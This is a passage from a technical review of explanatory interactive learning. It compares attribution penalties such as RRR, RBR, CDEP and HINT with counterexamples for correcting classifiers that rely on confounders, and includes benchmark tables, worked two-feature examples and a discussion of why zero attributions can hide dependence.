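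One network used the hyperspectral images, with filters that span wavelengths as well as positions. Another, a standard image network called VGG-16 with pre-trained weights, used ordinary colour (RGB) images made from three of the bands. Both were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, for which guessing gives 50%. The RGB network reached 89% and the hyperspectral network 99%, which seemed suspiciously high for such a difficult task.

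Grad-CAM maps suggested why. The hyperspectral network's maps covered large areas of the tissue for healthy leaves but highlighted the agar for inoculated ones, even those with obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar under inoculated leaves reflected light differently from the agar under healthy ones. The RGB network also relied largely on the background.

A plant physiologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason, so the masks covered everything except the leaf. The paper also introduces counterexamples, but Schramowski and colleagues tested them only on the decoy version of Fashion-MNIST. For the leaves, they considered both counterexamples and the penalty valid, and chose the penalty because the networks were differentiable. They retrained each network from the same initial weights.

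Every test image contained the confounder, so the researchers made versions without it by filling in the background of the hyperspectral images. One version used the average colour of the background in each band, and the other used the average of the whole training images.

| Network and test images | Uncorrected | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| RGB, original background | 89% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, original background | 99% | 95% |
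| Hyperspectral, average background | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, average of whole image | 50% | 82% |

After the correction, the hyperspectral network's maps stayed on the leaf and often highlighted the spots. The maps alone are weak evidence, because Schramowski and colleagues chose λ = 20 by inspecting them. The results on the altered test images are better evidence that the network's behaviour changed. They also suggest that the uncorrected network did not rely on the agar alone, since it still reached 81% when every image had the same background and only the leaf could distinguish them. It fell to 50% with the other filling, perhaps partly because those images were so unfamiliar, so the six-point gain is the safer estimate of the improvement.

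The correction failed for the RGB network. Schramowski and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.1 to 1,000, and none gave acceptable maps in all five runs. Their explanation is that the hyperspectral network mainly used wavelengths outside the visible range, where the leaf tissue carries information about the disease. A background penalty can redirect a network only to evidence the input contains.

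### RBR: influence functions

The RGB leaves were also a test case for a different penalty. Shao, Skryagin and colleagues, in *Right for Better Reasons*, objected in 2021 that an input gradient treats the trained model as fixed, so it cannot show how the model itself would change if a training example were different. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate this effect. For the influence of a training example on the weights θ, the formula is

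H⁻¹ ∇ₓ∇_θ L,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. Shao and colleagues are mainly interested in the rest of the formula, so they replace the inverse of H with the identity matrix. What remains describes how a change in the input would alter the gradient that the example contributes to training. Their loss, RBR ("right for better reasons"), multiplies this influence by the input gradient:

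L_exp = Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · IFₙⱼ · Gₙⱼ)²,

where IF is the simplified influence, summed over the weights, and G is the input gradient from the RRR loss.

For the two-feature model at the input (1, 1), the influence of x₂ is (1 − p)(2pw₂ − 1). With weights (1, 2), this is 0.133. Multiplying it by the input gradient of −1.81 and squaring the result gives a penalty of 0.058, compared with 3.28 for the RRR loss. With weights (3, 0), the influence is −0.047 even though the model ignores x₂. Multiplying by the input gradient is therefore necessary, because the gradient is zero for these weights and makes the penalty zero. However, the penalty at this input is also almost zero with weights (2.48, 0.52), because the influence is close to zero, although the confounder x₂ still contributes about 17% of the logit.

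The masks can contain −1 as well as 0 and 1. Shao and colleagues intend −1 to encourage the use of a feature, but the printed formula squares the mask value, so −1 has the same effect as 1.

RBR requires a lot of computation because its penalty already contains a second derivative, which training has to differentiate once more. Shao and colleagues reported only a small overhead on Decoy MNIST, 9 minutes compared with 7 for the RRR loss, but they used a tiny network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 units. Friedrich and colleagues, with a convolutional network, needed 1,009 seconds compared with 492. They also had to cap L_exp at a chosen maximum to stop the gradients from exploding. With a plain cap, the penalty is constant above the maximum and provides no gradient, so the worst violations go uncorrected until something else brings them below the cap. Choosing λ is also difficult. The values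 that Shao and colleagues used in different experiments range from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁸.

One experiment compared accuracy on RGB images of the leaves when the background was randomised with accuracy when the leaf was randomised. Another did the same for photographs of horses and dogs in which a source tag was the confounder.

| Test images | Uncorrected | RRR | RBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves, background randomised | 50% | 54% | 62% |
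| Leaves, leaf randomised | 70% | 54% | 51% |
| Horses and dogs, tag randomised | 71% | 81% | 84% |
| Horses and dogs, all but the tag randomised | 74% | 65% | 76% |

A corrected network should score high in the first and third rows and low in the other two. For the leaves, RBR did better on both measures, but 62% accuracy is still poor. For the photographs, RBR had the highest accuracy without the tag. But when it had little except the tag to use, it was slightly more accurate than the uncorrected network, which suggests that it still used the tag.

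### CDEP: contributions instead of gradients

Rieger and colleagues avoid gradients in the explanation altogether. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), splits each logit into two parts, β for the contribution of a chosen group of features and γ for everything else. The program carries this split through the network layer by layer, and at the end β + γ equals the logit. The penalty is

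L_exp = Σₙ Σ_S |β(xₙ, S) − t(xₙ, S)|,

where S runs over the groups and t is the contribution the user wants, usually zero. Rieger and colleagues also put the scores through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities.

In the two-feature model, the logit of 3 splits into β = 2 for x₂ and γ = 1 for x₁. Before the softmax, the penalty on x₂ is therefore 2, and its derivative with respect to w₁ is zero. But β is the weight multiplied by the feature's value, so at the input (1, 0) it is zero whatever w₂ is, while the logit's gradient with respect to x₂ is still 2.

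Because S can be any group, the user can also object to something with no fixed location, such as colour. Rieger and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 on ColorMNIST, in which each digit has its own colour in the training images and the colours are inverted in the test images. A single pixel carries colour but no shape, so they penalised the contributions of individual pixels but not those of groups. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, while the RRR loss left it at 0.2%. The correction was only partial, since a network can reach far higher accuracy on ordinary digits.

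CDEP calculates β during the forward pass, so training needs only one ordinary backward pass. A developer can also freeze the early layers of a pre-trained network and skip their gradients. Rieger and colleagues describe the method as often orders of magnitude faster and more memory-efficient than gradient penalties. This advantage appears with large, mostly frozen networks. On Decoy MNIST, where they trained the whole of a small network, CDEP was slower than the RRR loss and used about 50% more memory. One pass through the data took 17.1 seconds with CDEP and 11.2 seconds with the RRR loss.

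The ISIC skin-lesion images were such a case. About half of the benign images contain a coloured patch, and none of the cancerous ones do. Rieger and colleagues found the patches automatically by their unusual colour, then trained only the last layers of a VGG-16. On test images without patches, CDEP raised the F1 score from 0.56 to 0.61. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found. Removing the images with patches from the training data gave an F1 of 0.59. The RRR loss lowered the score to 0.46, but memory limits had restricted training with it to small batches and prevented a wide search for good settings.

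In 2022, Friedrich and colleagues tested several methods on Decoy MNIST with arbitrary masks, which covered neither the digit nor the patch. Such masks contain no useful feedback, so accuracy should stay the same. With CDEP it rose by 17.8 percentage points, almost as much as the 18.2 points with correct masks. On the clothing version, accuracy rose by 12.2 points with arbitrary masks and 18.4 with correct ones. Most of CDEP's gain therefore came from something other than the user's correction, perhaps a general smoothing effect of the extra term.

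### Adaptive-CaRe: a penalty without a user

A more recent variant applies the idea to tables of patient data. Bhasker, Kolbinger and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-CaRe*, multiply each input gradient by the feature's value and penalise the result for features that are not plausible causes of the outcome:

L_exp = (1/N) Σₙ Σⱼ |xₙⱼ · ∂f/∂xₙⱼ| (1 − Aⱼ).

Here A is 1 for permitted features, the reverse of its use in the RRR loss, and is the same for every patient. An algorithm called Fast Causal Inference sets A by testing which variables are statistically independent of each other and inferring which features could be causes of the outcome. It also permits features that share a hidden common cause with the outcome, on the grounds that they improve prediction. Because no person supplies A, the method is not strictly XIL, but a doctor's list of irrelevant features could replace the algorithm.

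Multiplying by the feature's value makes the penalty zero wherever the feature is zero, as in CDEP. If zero is the feature's average, the penalty acts mainly on patients with unusual values.

The main test used artificial data with two true causes of the outcome, a feature of pure noise, a spurious feature that followed the outcome only in the training data, and a proxy that was an effect of the outcome, as a fever is an effect of a disease. The penalty lowered a small network's F1 score on the training data from 0.99 to 0.89 and left its test score at 0.81. Bhasker and colleagues found that the penalised network gave more weight to the true causes. They present the smaller gap between training and test scores as a sign of robustness, although the network predicted no better on the test data.

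The proxy probably explains this. It follows the outcome just as closely in the test data, where it alone would classify about 98% of the examples correctly, but the penalty suppressed it along with the spurious feature because it is not a cause. On a benchmark for diagnosing high blood pressure, a strong penalty gave an F1 score of 0.56, compared with 0.67 for a weaker one and 0.70 for a network with ordinary regularisation. Whether a non-causal feature is irrelevant depends on whether its link to the outcome will hold where the model is used, which the causal graph does not show.

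### HINT: rewarding the relevant regions

The losses so far discourage attribution in the wrong place, while *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) encourages it in the right place. The paper studies models that answer questions about photographs but tend to ignore the picture. When asked what colour some bananas are, such a model may answer "yellow" because that is the usual answer in the training data.

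To find out which regions matter, the method uses records of people who sharpened parts of a blurred photograph until they could answer the question. These existed for about 6% of the training data. Each region r receives a human importance score from these records and a network importance αᵣ, the sum of the derivatives of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's features. The two scales are not comparable, so HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning) compares only the rankings:

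L = Σ |αᵣ′ − αᵣ| + λ L_pred,

where the sum covers every pair of regions that the network ranks in the opposite order to people. In this formula λ multiplies the prediction loss, so a larger value weakens the correction.

In 2019, Selvaraju and colleagues applied a ranking loss to the network's gradients and raised accuracy from 39.5% to 46.7% on VQA-CP, a test in which the common answers differ between training and testing. When they applied the same loss to the network's attention weights, which determine how much each region contributes to a summary of the picture, accuracy was almost unchanged at 39.4%. Later layers may not use that summary, so correct attention may not affect the answer, whereas the gradient depends on all the layers between the region and the answer.

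A follow-up, *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020), found that the improvement was real but, as with CDEP, hardly depended on the feedback. HINT reached 48.2% when trained with the human marks, 48.0% with irrelevant regions and 48.1% with random scores, even when the random scores changed in every pass through the data.

### Penalising wrong reasons or rewarding right ones

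Penalising one confounder doesn't stop the model from relying on another. If the two-feature model had a second confounder x₃, masking only x₂ would give the weights (0, 0, 3) a penalty of zero. Doctors more often place a ruler beside a skin lesion they consider cancerous, and Rieger and colleagues found that their network relied on rulers both before and after the correction for coloured patches. Friedrich and colleagues found that a network corrected with the RRR loss used the dark corners of some skin images. In the horse photographs, the RBR network's attributions moved from the source tag to the horse or its rider, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the rider could be a confounder too.

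A reward has the opposite weakness, because it does not forbid the confounder. For the weights (1, 2), HINT's ranking loss is 1, since the confounder ranks above the relevant feature. For (1.6, 1.4) the order is correct and the loss is zero, but the confounder still contributes 47% of the logit. The version of HINT that Friedrich and colleagues tested is stricter:

L_exp = (1/N) Σₙ (norm(GradCAM(xₙ)) − Mₙ)²,

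where M is 1 on the relevant region and 0 elsewhere. Attribution on a confounder adds to this loss, so the formula combines a reward with a penalty.

HINT left accuracy on the decoy clothing images at 58.2%, and Friedrich and colleagues suspect that rewarding relevant regions was not enough to overcome the confounder. But in their own experiments HINT gained 21 points when the masks covered only half of each relevant region, which complicates that explanation. Unstable training may be part of the problem, since they report that HINT sometimes collapsed to random guessing unless they set λ carefully.

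The choice also depends on what the user knows. Schramowski and colleagues prefer penalties for scientific work because experts often cannot specify a correct explanation in advance. Before spots appeared on an infected leaf, nobody could say which part of it should matter. The physiologist could still mask the whole background, which also excludes confounders there that nobody has noticed, but the mask does not protect against a wrong reason within the leaf. CDEP lets the user either rule out a feature or specify how important it should be, since the target t need not be zero. Rieger and colleagues used it to increase the importance of race in a model that predicts reoffending, so that the network could account for differences between groups. The share of innocent black defendants it rated as high-risk fell from 47% to 39%, and the share for white defendants fell from 22% to 20%.

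### The variants side by side

The last two columns give figures from Friedrich and colleagues for a small convolutional network on Decoy MNIST, with training time as a multiple of the uncorrected network's 96 seconds. They chose each λ by accuracy on the unconfounded test set, which a user with only confounded data could not do. A dash means they did not test the method.

| Loss | What the added term acts on | Models it fits | λ | Training time |
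|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | Input gradient inside the mask | Differentiable | 10 | 5.1 |
| GradMask | Input gradient of the difference between two logits, outside an outline | Differentiable, two classes | – | – |
| RRR-G | Grad-CAM map inside the mask | Convolutional | 1 | 3.0 |
| RBR | Input gradient times influence inside the mask | Differentiable, with higher derivatives | 100,000 | 10.5 |
| CDEP | Contribution of a feature group to the logits | Networks whose layers allow the decomposition | 1,000,000 | 4.7 |
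| Adaptive-CaRe | Input gradient times feature value, for non-causal features | Differentiable; tested on tables | – | – |
| HINT | Mismatch between attribution and relevant regions | Differentiable; convolutional with Grad-CAM | 1,000 | 3.0 |

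## Which corrects a model better, counterexamples or an attribution penalty?

When exact masks cover every training image, counterexamples and the RRR loss correct a network about equally well, as Teso and Kersting's 2019 decoy experiment had suggested. The two methods differ more when masks are incomplete or scarce, or when the confounder does not occupy a separate region of the image.

### Six methods on three datasets

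The broadest comparison of XIL methods is a benchmark that Friedrich and colleagues first posted in 2022. It includes counterexamples, four penalties (RRR, RRR-G, RBR and CDEP) and HINT, which rewards attribution on the relevant region. On two of the datasets, Decoy MNIST and its clothing version, the researchers trained a small convolutional network for 50 epochs, with a perfect mask for each of the 60,000 training images. The counterexample method added one copy of every image, with random values in place of the decoy patch.

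The third dataset, ISIC19, contains about 21,000 photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions, some with a coloured patch beside the lesion. For this dataset, training started from a pre-trained VGG-16 network. In the test images, the decoy's shade is random, and the skin photographs contain no coloured patches. The table gives the average test accuracy, in per cent, over five runs.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy clothing | ISIC19 |
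|---|---|---|---|
| Data without decoys | 98.8 | 89.1 | – |
| Uncorrected | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 |
| RRR | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 |
| RRR-G | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 |
| RBR | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |

On the digits, every method recovered most of the lost accuracy. On the clothing images, RRR matched a network that had never seen a decoy, counterexamples and RBR came close, RRR-G and CDEP closed only about two thirds of the gap, and HINT closed none of it. The four penalties (RRR, RBR, RRR-G and CDEP) differed by up to 12.7 points, far more than the 1.7 points between RRR and counterexamples.

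Those 1.7 points exceed the variation between runs, but the setup slightly favoured the penalties. Friedrich and colleagues chose each penalty's λ by accuracy on the unconfounded test set, whereas counterexamples have no λ to tune. For the counterexamples, they made only one copy per image, although more copies had raised accuracy by a few points in Teso and Kersting's experiment.

Counterexamples were also the fastest correction when each image had one copy. A training run on Decoy MNIST took 178 seconds, while HINT, the next fastest, took 286. Using five copies per image would probably cancel this advantage.

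### The wrong-reason score

Users rarely have an unconfounded test set, so Friedrich and colleagues introduced a second measure that needs only attribution maps and masks. To compute the wrong-reason score (WR) for an image, a program sets the negative values in its map to zero and rescales the rest to lie between 0 and 1. It then counts the masked pixels above a threshold α, which can be the average pixel value over all the maps in the test set:

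WR = (masked pixels with attribution above α) / (all masked pixels).

If 4 of the 16 pixels in a decoy patch exceed the threshold, the score is 25%. A lower score is better. The published figures are averages over all test images that contain the confounder. Because of the threshold, the score measures how much of the patch the map highlights, not how strongly. If a patch counts against the predicted class, its score is zero because the program discards negative values.

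Each cell below gives the score in per cent for input gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME, in that order.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy clothing | ISIC19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 23.1 / 38.7 / 59.8 | 25.0 / 34.8 / 57.6 | 33.2 / 35.2 / 63.6 |
| RRR | 0.0 / 13.3 / 32.1 | 0.0 / 24.2 / 27.4 | 16.6 / 27.4 / 58.9 |
| RRR-G | 11.9 / 1.5 / 33.3 | 2.1 / 4.6 / 38.1 | 11.9 / 0.9 / 34.7 |
| RBR | 2.0 / 15.2 / 37.7 | 6.0 / 16.0 / 34.9 | 17.2 / 28.5 / 58.0 |
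| CDEP | 15.0 / 27.8 / 37.9 | 15.9 / 39.1 / 40.2 | 25.5 / 5.4 / 67.4 |
| HINT | 11.9 / 46.8 / 53.8 | 29.4 / 27.8 / 51.4 | 31.1 / 22.0 / 60.9 |
| Counterexamples | 7.3 / 14.7 / 36.9 | 8.1 / 24.4 / 31.1 | 32.7 / 36.6 / 61.5 |

A penalty tends to work best on the explanation method it was trained with. On Decoy MNIST, RRR lowered the score under input gradients from 23.1% to zero, but the same network still scored 13.3% under Grad-CAM and 32.1% under LIME. RRR-G, which penalises Grad-CAM maps, had the lowest Grad-CAM score on all three datasets. Friedrich and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the explanation method. They also inspected 200 maps by hand for each combination of correction and explanation method, and found that maps of the same network could contradict each other.

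A score of zero under input gradients is weak evidence for RRR, because training pushed those gradients towards zero. The Grad-CAM and LIME columns allow a fairer comparison with counterexamples, since neither method trained on those maps. The two methods have similar scores in these columns. On the clothing images, RRR scored 24.2% and counterexamples 24.4% under Grad-CAM, while under LIME they scored 27.4% and 31.1%.

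The remaining LIME scores are hard to interpret. RRR restored full accuracy on the digits, yet LIME still highlighted about a third of the patch. Some of this could be noise that LIME would produce in any corner, but the benchmark gives no scores for a network trained without decoys to compare against.

### Skin lesions: lower scores, same accuracy

On ISIC19, 16 of the 18 wrong-reason scores fell, but no method raised accuracy. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the corrections can improve a model's explanations without improving its accuracy, and treat this as a reason to measure both.

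A second test set in their supplement makes the result look less favourable. It has the same malignant images, but all its benign images include a coloured patch. Since patches occur only beside benign lesions in this dataset, a network that uses them should do better on this set. The uncorrected network reached 93.0% accuracy with patches and 88.4% without, a gap of 4.6 points. A successful correction should narrow this gap. With RRR it grew to 6.1 points, although RRR had halved the score under input gradients. The gap was 5.1 points with counterexamples and 3.9 with RRR-G, changes too small to separate from the variation between runs. Images with patches may also be easier for other reasons, but this would have affected the uncorrected network too.

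By this measure, the corrections changed the maps more than they changed the network's use of the patches. Friedrich and colleagues suspected that these photographs contained other confounders, such as dark corners, and ran their remaining tests only on the decoy datasets.

### Arbitrary and incomplete masks

Perfect masks are unrealistic, so the benchmark also tested two kinds of faulty feedback. An arbitrary mask, which should leave accuracy unchanged, covers a small uninformative rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom edge. An incomplete mask covers half of the correct region. The table gives the change in test accuracy from the uncorrected network, in percentage points, first for the digits and then for the clothing.

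| Method | Arbitrary mask | Half mask | Full mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +3.3 / +1.4 | +19.6 / +24.2 | +19.9 / +31.1 |
| RRR-G | −4.2 / +7.9 | +9.5 / +12.4 | +18.5 / +20.3 |
| RBR | −22.1 / −37.3 | +17.2 / +16.0 | +20.2 / +29.3 |
| CDEP | +17.8 / +12.2 | +17.9 / +16.8 | +18.2 / +18.4 |
| HINT | +4.1 / −3.2 | +17.7 / +21.0 | +17.7 / −0.1 |
| Counterexamples | +0.3 / −1.2 | +6.7 / +3.4 | +20.0 / +29.4 |

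CDEP failed this sanity check, as noted earlier, but with empty masks its gains were only 3.5 and 6.0 points, smaller than the variation between runs. CDEP apparently needs some region to penalise, but the choice of region hardly mattered on the digits.

RBR failed in the opposite way, by losing accuracy. On the clothing images, arbitrary masks reduced its accuracy to about 21%, and Friedrich and colleagues presume that training collapsed into random guessing. On the digits, the standard deviation over five runs was 39.6 points, so some runs probably collapsed while others did not. Counterexamples passed the test most clearly, because random values in an uninformative strip of the image don't alter the information needed for classification.

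The ranking reversed when the masks covered only half the patch. RRR kept nearly all of its improvement on the digits and most of it on the clothing. Counterexamples gained only 6.7 points on the digits and 3.4 on the clothing, compared with 20.0 and 29.4 with full masks. The copies still contain the other half of the patch in its original shade, and eight pixels reveal the label as reliably as sixteen. The original images, with the whole patch, also remain in the training set, so nothing in the enlarged dataset contradicts the rule that the shade indicates the class.

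RRR's success here is harder to explain, because its mask does not cover the other half either. In a linear model with one feature for each half of the patch, both corrections would fail, because weights that rely only on the unmarked half would incur no penalty and would fit every counterexample. RRR's advantage must therefore come from the network, probably because a convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere. This network's 5 by 5 pixel filters cover both halves of a 4 by 4 patch at once, so a network that relies on the shade of the unmarked half will usually have large gradients in the marked half too. A network without shared filters might not benefit in the same way.

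A user who corrects a model with counterexamples should mark too much rather than too little. Marking some extra background does little harm, as the arbitrary masks show, but missing part of the confounder can undo most of the correction.

### Few masks and late corrections

In another test, Friedrich and colleagues provided masks for only a random subset of the 60,000 training images. Accuracy rose with the number of masks for every method, and masks for a small fraction of the images were enough for a good correction. RRR needed only a few dozen masks, while counterexamples needed the most of the six methods.

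The difference follows from how each correction enters the loss. A hundred counterexamples among 60,000 original images make up about one training example in 600, and the model can still lower its loss on the other 599 by using the patch. A penalty on a hundred images is just as rare, but raising λ can make each one count for much more. Counterexamples have no λ, but a program can partly compensate by making many copies from a single mask. The benchmark did not do this, so it probably overstates how many masks a user would have to draw.

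Ghitu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about penalties in 2025. Their robust variant of RRR reduced the model's reliance on shortcuts with masks on 20% of the training examples, and the quality of the masks mattered more than their number.

The experiments so far applied the correction from the start of training, but people usually notice a confounder in a model that already relies on it. Friedrich and colleagues therefore trained networks for 50 epochs without correction and then switched it on. Counterexamples, RRR, RRR-G and HINT all restored test accuracy, but CDEP and RBR did not.

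With RRR, accuracy first dropped steeply and then rose again. Friedrich and colleagues suggest more careful tuning. The penalty probably overwhelmed the prediction loss for a while. In the two-feature model, the penalty is thousands of times larger when the model predicts confidently than when its weights are small, as they typically are early in training. A λ that suits an untrained network can therefore be far too large for a trained one. Counterexamples avoid this particular problem because they enter training through the ordinary prediction loss.

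### Several explanation methods in one loss

If each penalty mainly improves its own kind of map, one remedy is to penalise several kinds at once. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, added up the penalties, each with its own weight:

L = L_pred + Σᵢ λᵢ Lᵢ.

They tested this on the two decoy datasets with the benchmark's network, and also combined penalties with counterexamples. The table shows a selection of the results, all in percentages. The last four columns are wrong-reason scores on Decoy MNIST. One of these is for integrated gradients, which add up the input gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

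| Correction | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, clothing | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9 | 58.3 | 23.1 | 38.7 | 41.3 | 59.8 |
| RRR | 98.8 | 89.4 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 32.1 |
| RRR-G | 97.4 | 78.6 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 21.0 | 33.3 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 | 7.3 | 14.7 | 19.0 | 36.9 |
| RRR + RRR-G | 98.1 | 86.9 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 29.6 |
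| RRR + RRR-G + RBR | 98.3 | 88.4 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 27.9 |
| RRR + counterexamples | 98.8 | 89.3 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 0.0 | 29.6 |
| RRR-G + counterexamples | 96.7 | 86.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 16.9 | 30.2 |

Combining RRR and RRR-G gave low scores under three of the four explanation methods, which neither penalty achieved alone. LIME scores improved only slightly. Combining penalties also has a drawback, because RRR-G alone had a lower Grad-CAM score than any combination in the table.

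Adding RRR-G to RRR lowered accuracy on both datasets. Friedrich and colleagues also combined counterexamples with each of the four penalties and with HINT, and none of the five pairs was more accurate than the better of its two methods alone. The weaker methods did become more accurate when combined with a strong one. For example, HINT's accuracy on the clothing images rose from 58.2% to 89.4% with RRR and to 87.3% with counterexamples.

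These experiments used complete masks. With those masks, RRR and counterexamples each came close to the best possible accuracy, so combining them could improve it only a little. The 2022 paper had suggested the combination to protect counterexamples against incomplete masks, but the 2023 experiments did not test whether it does.

### Gender classification in photographs

Confounders in ordinary photographs are less clear-cut than a grey patch. Gender classifiers, for example, often rely on stereotypical objects or surroundings. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on 1,830 COCO photographs of single people, half labelled male and half female. The masks covered everything outside the person's outline, so clothing counted as relevant.

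The researchers simulated the user and corrected five images in each round. CAIPI produced the counterexamples by making one, three or five copies of each image and altering the background, for example by inverting its colours. The penalty, which they call RRR, compared the masks with either Grad-CAM maps or bounded logit attention (BLA), an explanation module that learns together with the network. A hybrid method used both counterexamples and the penalty. The researchers chose either images the network was uncertain about or images it classified correctly with more than 90% confidence.

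The table shows the main differences among the 22 corrected versions of the EfficientNet-B0 network. All the corrected networks in the table use Grad-CAM. Background share is the proportion of total attribution that falls outside the person.

| Correction | Images chosen | Copies | Accuracy | Background share | Women's share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 74.6% | 74% | 53.8% |
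| Counterexamples | Uncertain | 1 | 75.4% | 70% | 52.8% |
| Counterexamples | Uncertain | 5 | 71.2% | 82% | 48.7% |
| Counterexamples | Confident | 5 | 66.1% | 58% | 52.0% |
| Penalty | Confident | – | 71.1% | 67% | 52.6% |
| Hybrid | Confident | 1 | 73.3% | 51% | 52.9% |

The hybrid was the most effective at moving attribution onto the person, followed by counterexamples and then the penalty. Accuracy usually fell by a few points. Satriani and colleagues name counterexamples as the exception, but the gain from 74.6% to 75.4% is about two images in a test set of 257. One hybrid version with BLA was also slightly more accurate than the uncorrected network, at 74.9%.

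Images that the model classified confidently were usually the better choice for correction. This supports the concern that active learning, which usually selects examples the model is uncertain about, misses inputs on which a model is right for the wrong reasons.

The evidence on bias is weaker. Women made up 53.8% of the uncorrected network's errors, and this share moved closer to half in 16 of the 22 corrected versions. But the share can move closer to half while errors increase. With five counterexamples for each confident image, women's share fell to 52.0%, but total errors rose so much that the number of misclassified women increased from about 35 to about 45. The version with the most even split, in which women made up 48.7% of errors, also had the highest background share, so better balance did not depend on the network relying more on the person.

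The test photographs presumably contain the same stereotypical backgrounds as the training photographs, so the network may have lost some of its accuracy because it no longer benefits from them. Separating this effect from ordinary damage to the network would require a test set in which background and gender are uncorrelated.

### Confounders of different shapes

A comparison from November 2026 does have such test sets. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) placed clothing from Fashion-MNIST on photographic backgrounds and used one of three confounders: a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. The confounder matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images and was assigned at random in the test images.

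The most successful correction also trained the network on copies that showed only the object, with everything else replaced by the average background. These copies, which are counterexamples in XIL terms, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, whereas penalties and rewards based on attributions raised it by at most 1.6. The copies worked best against the square and strongly correlated backgrounds. Dembinsky and colleagues also showed the corrected networks the object alone or the confounder alone, and found a corresponding shift towards relying on the object.

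This differs from the 2022 benchmark, in which RRR performed about as well as counterexamples. That may be partly because RRR penalises the size of the masked gradients, while Dembinsky and colleagues first rescaled each map to a fixed total. A network can lower a penalty on rescaled maps by enlarging the gradients on the object, without reducing those on the confounder. As in 2023, combining the methods did not produce the sum of their separate gains.

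The copies helped less against the colour cast, because the cast also covers the object and remains there when the background is gone. A mask describes this kind of confounder poorly. Penalties became more competitive, though their gains were also small.

Generated counterexamples and penalties on a direction inside the network don't require a mask. In the 2026 study by Delzer and Bender, average group accuracy over all nine datasets and versions was 64.7% for the uncorrected networks, 78.9% for the penalty RR-ClArC and 84.1% for CFKD's counterexamples.

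In these experiments, CFKD relied on an oracle and RR-ClArC relied on correct group labels. Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain those labels automatically, by clustering images with similar attribution maps. Clustering produced no usable labels in four of the nine cases. It produced usable labels for the follicle images, but RR-ClArC's accuracy fell from 79.8% with the correct labels to 68.8% with these, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%.

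## Does a zero attribution mean the model ignores the region?

An attribution penalty can reach zero while the model still depends entirely on the confounder. Take the function

f = 3x₂² − 2x₂³

and a training set in which the confounder x₂ always equals the label, 0 or 1. The function returns 0 for x₂ = 0 and 1 for x₂ = 1, so it fits every label from the confounder alone. Its derivative is 6x₂(1 − x₂), which is zero at both values. The function climbs steeply between them, but no training example lies there. Swapping one value of x₂ for the other reverses the answer.

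The RRR loss also fails to penalize the model's dependence on the region. If the logit is z = 6f − 3, it equals −3 or 3, and the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.953 on every example. The prediction loss is 0.049, and the penalty is exactly zero for every λ.

A counterexample that swaps x₂ and keeps the label has a loss of 3.049, so training on it would correct the model. Training on one that only shifts x₂ from 0 to 0.01 would not, because the shift changes f by about 0.0003 and raises the loss by less than 0.0001. Whether a counterexample exposes the problem therefore depends on how far it moves the confounder.

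In the two-feature model, the logit is linear and its gradient is the same everywhere, so a zero gradient does mean that the model ignores the feature. Networks can bend. Two ReLU units are enough to build

f = 2 max(0, x₂ − 0.25) − 2 max(0, x₂ − 0.75),

which also goes from 0 to 1 and is completely flat around both training values.

Other attribution methods can also assign zero to an input the model depends on. Integrated gradients detect the dependence at x₂ = 1 if their path starts at a baseline of 0. But at x₂ = 1.5 the first function equals zero, as it does at the baseline, so the attribution is zero even though the slope there is −4.5.

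In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that a user who sees only attributions from certain methods cannot in general do better than guessing whether a model responds to a spurious feature. The result holds for model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks and for attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of the features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, another widely used method, have both properties. Plain gradients are reliable for infinitesimally small changes, but not for larger ones. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs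 instead, and training on counterexamples applies much the same idea to correcting the model.

### Small random changes act as a gradient penalty

For small changes, the two kinds of correction are closely related. Suppose each copy of an input adds a random number ε to x₂, with mean zero and variance σ². The logit of the two-feature model changes from z to z + w₂ε. For a label y, the cross-entropy can be written as

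log(1 + eᶻ) − yz.

The second part is linear in z, so the noise does not change its average. The first part has the derivative p and the second derivative p(1 − p), which gives the approximation

log(1 + e^(z + w₂ε)) ≈ log(1 + eᶻ) + p w₂ε + ½ p(1 − p) w₂²ε².

Averaging over many copies removes the middle term, because ε has mean zero, and turns ε² into σ². The expected extra loss is therefore about

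(σ²/2) · p(1 − p) · w₂².

Since w₂ is the logit's gradient with respect to x₂, this penalizes the squared input gradient, with σ²/2 in place of λ. If the mask covers several features with independent noise, the penalty sums the squares of their weights.

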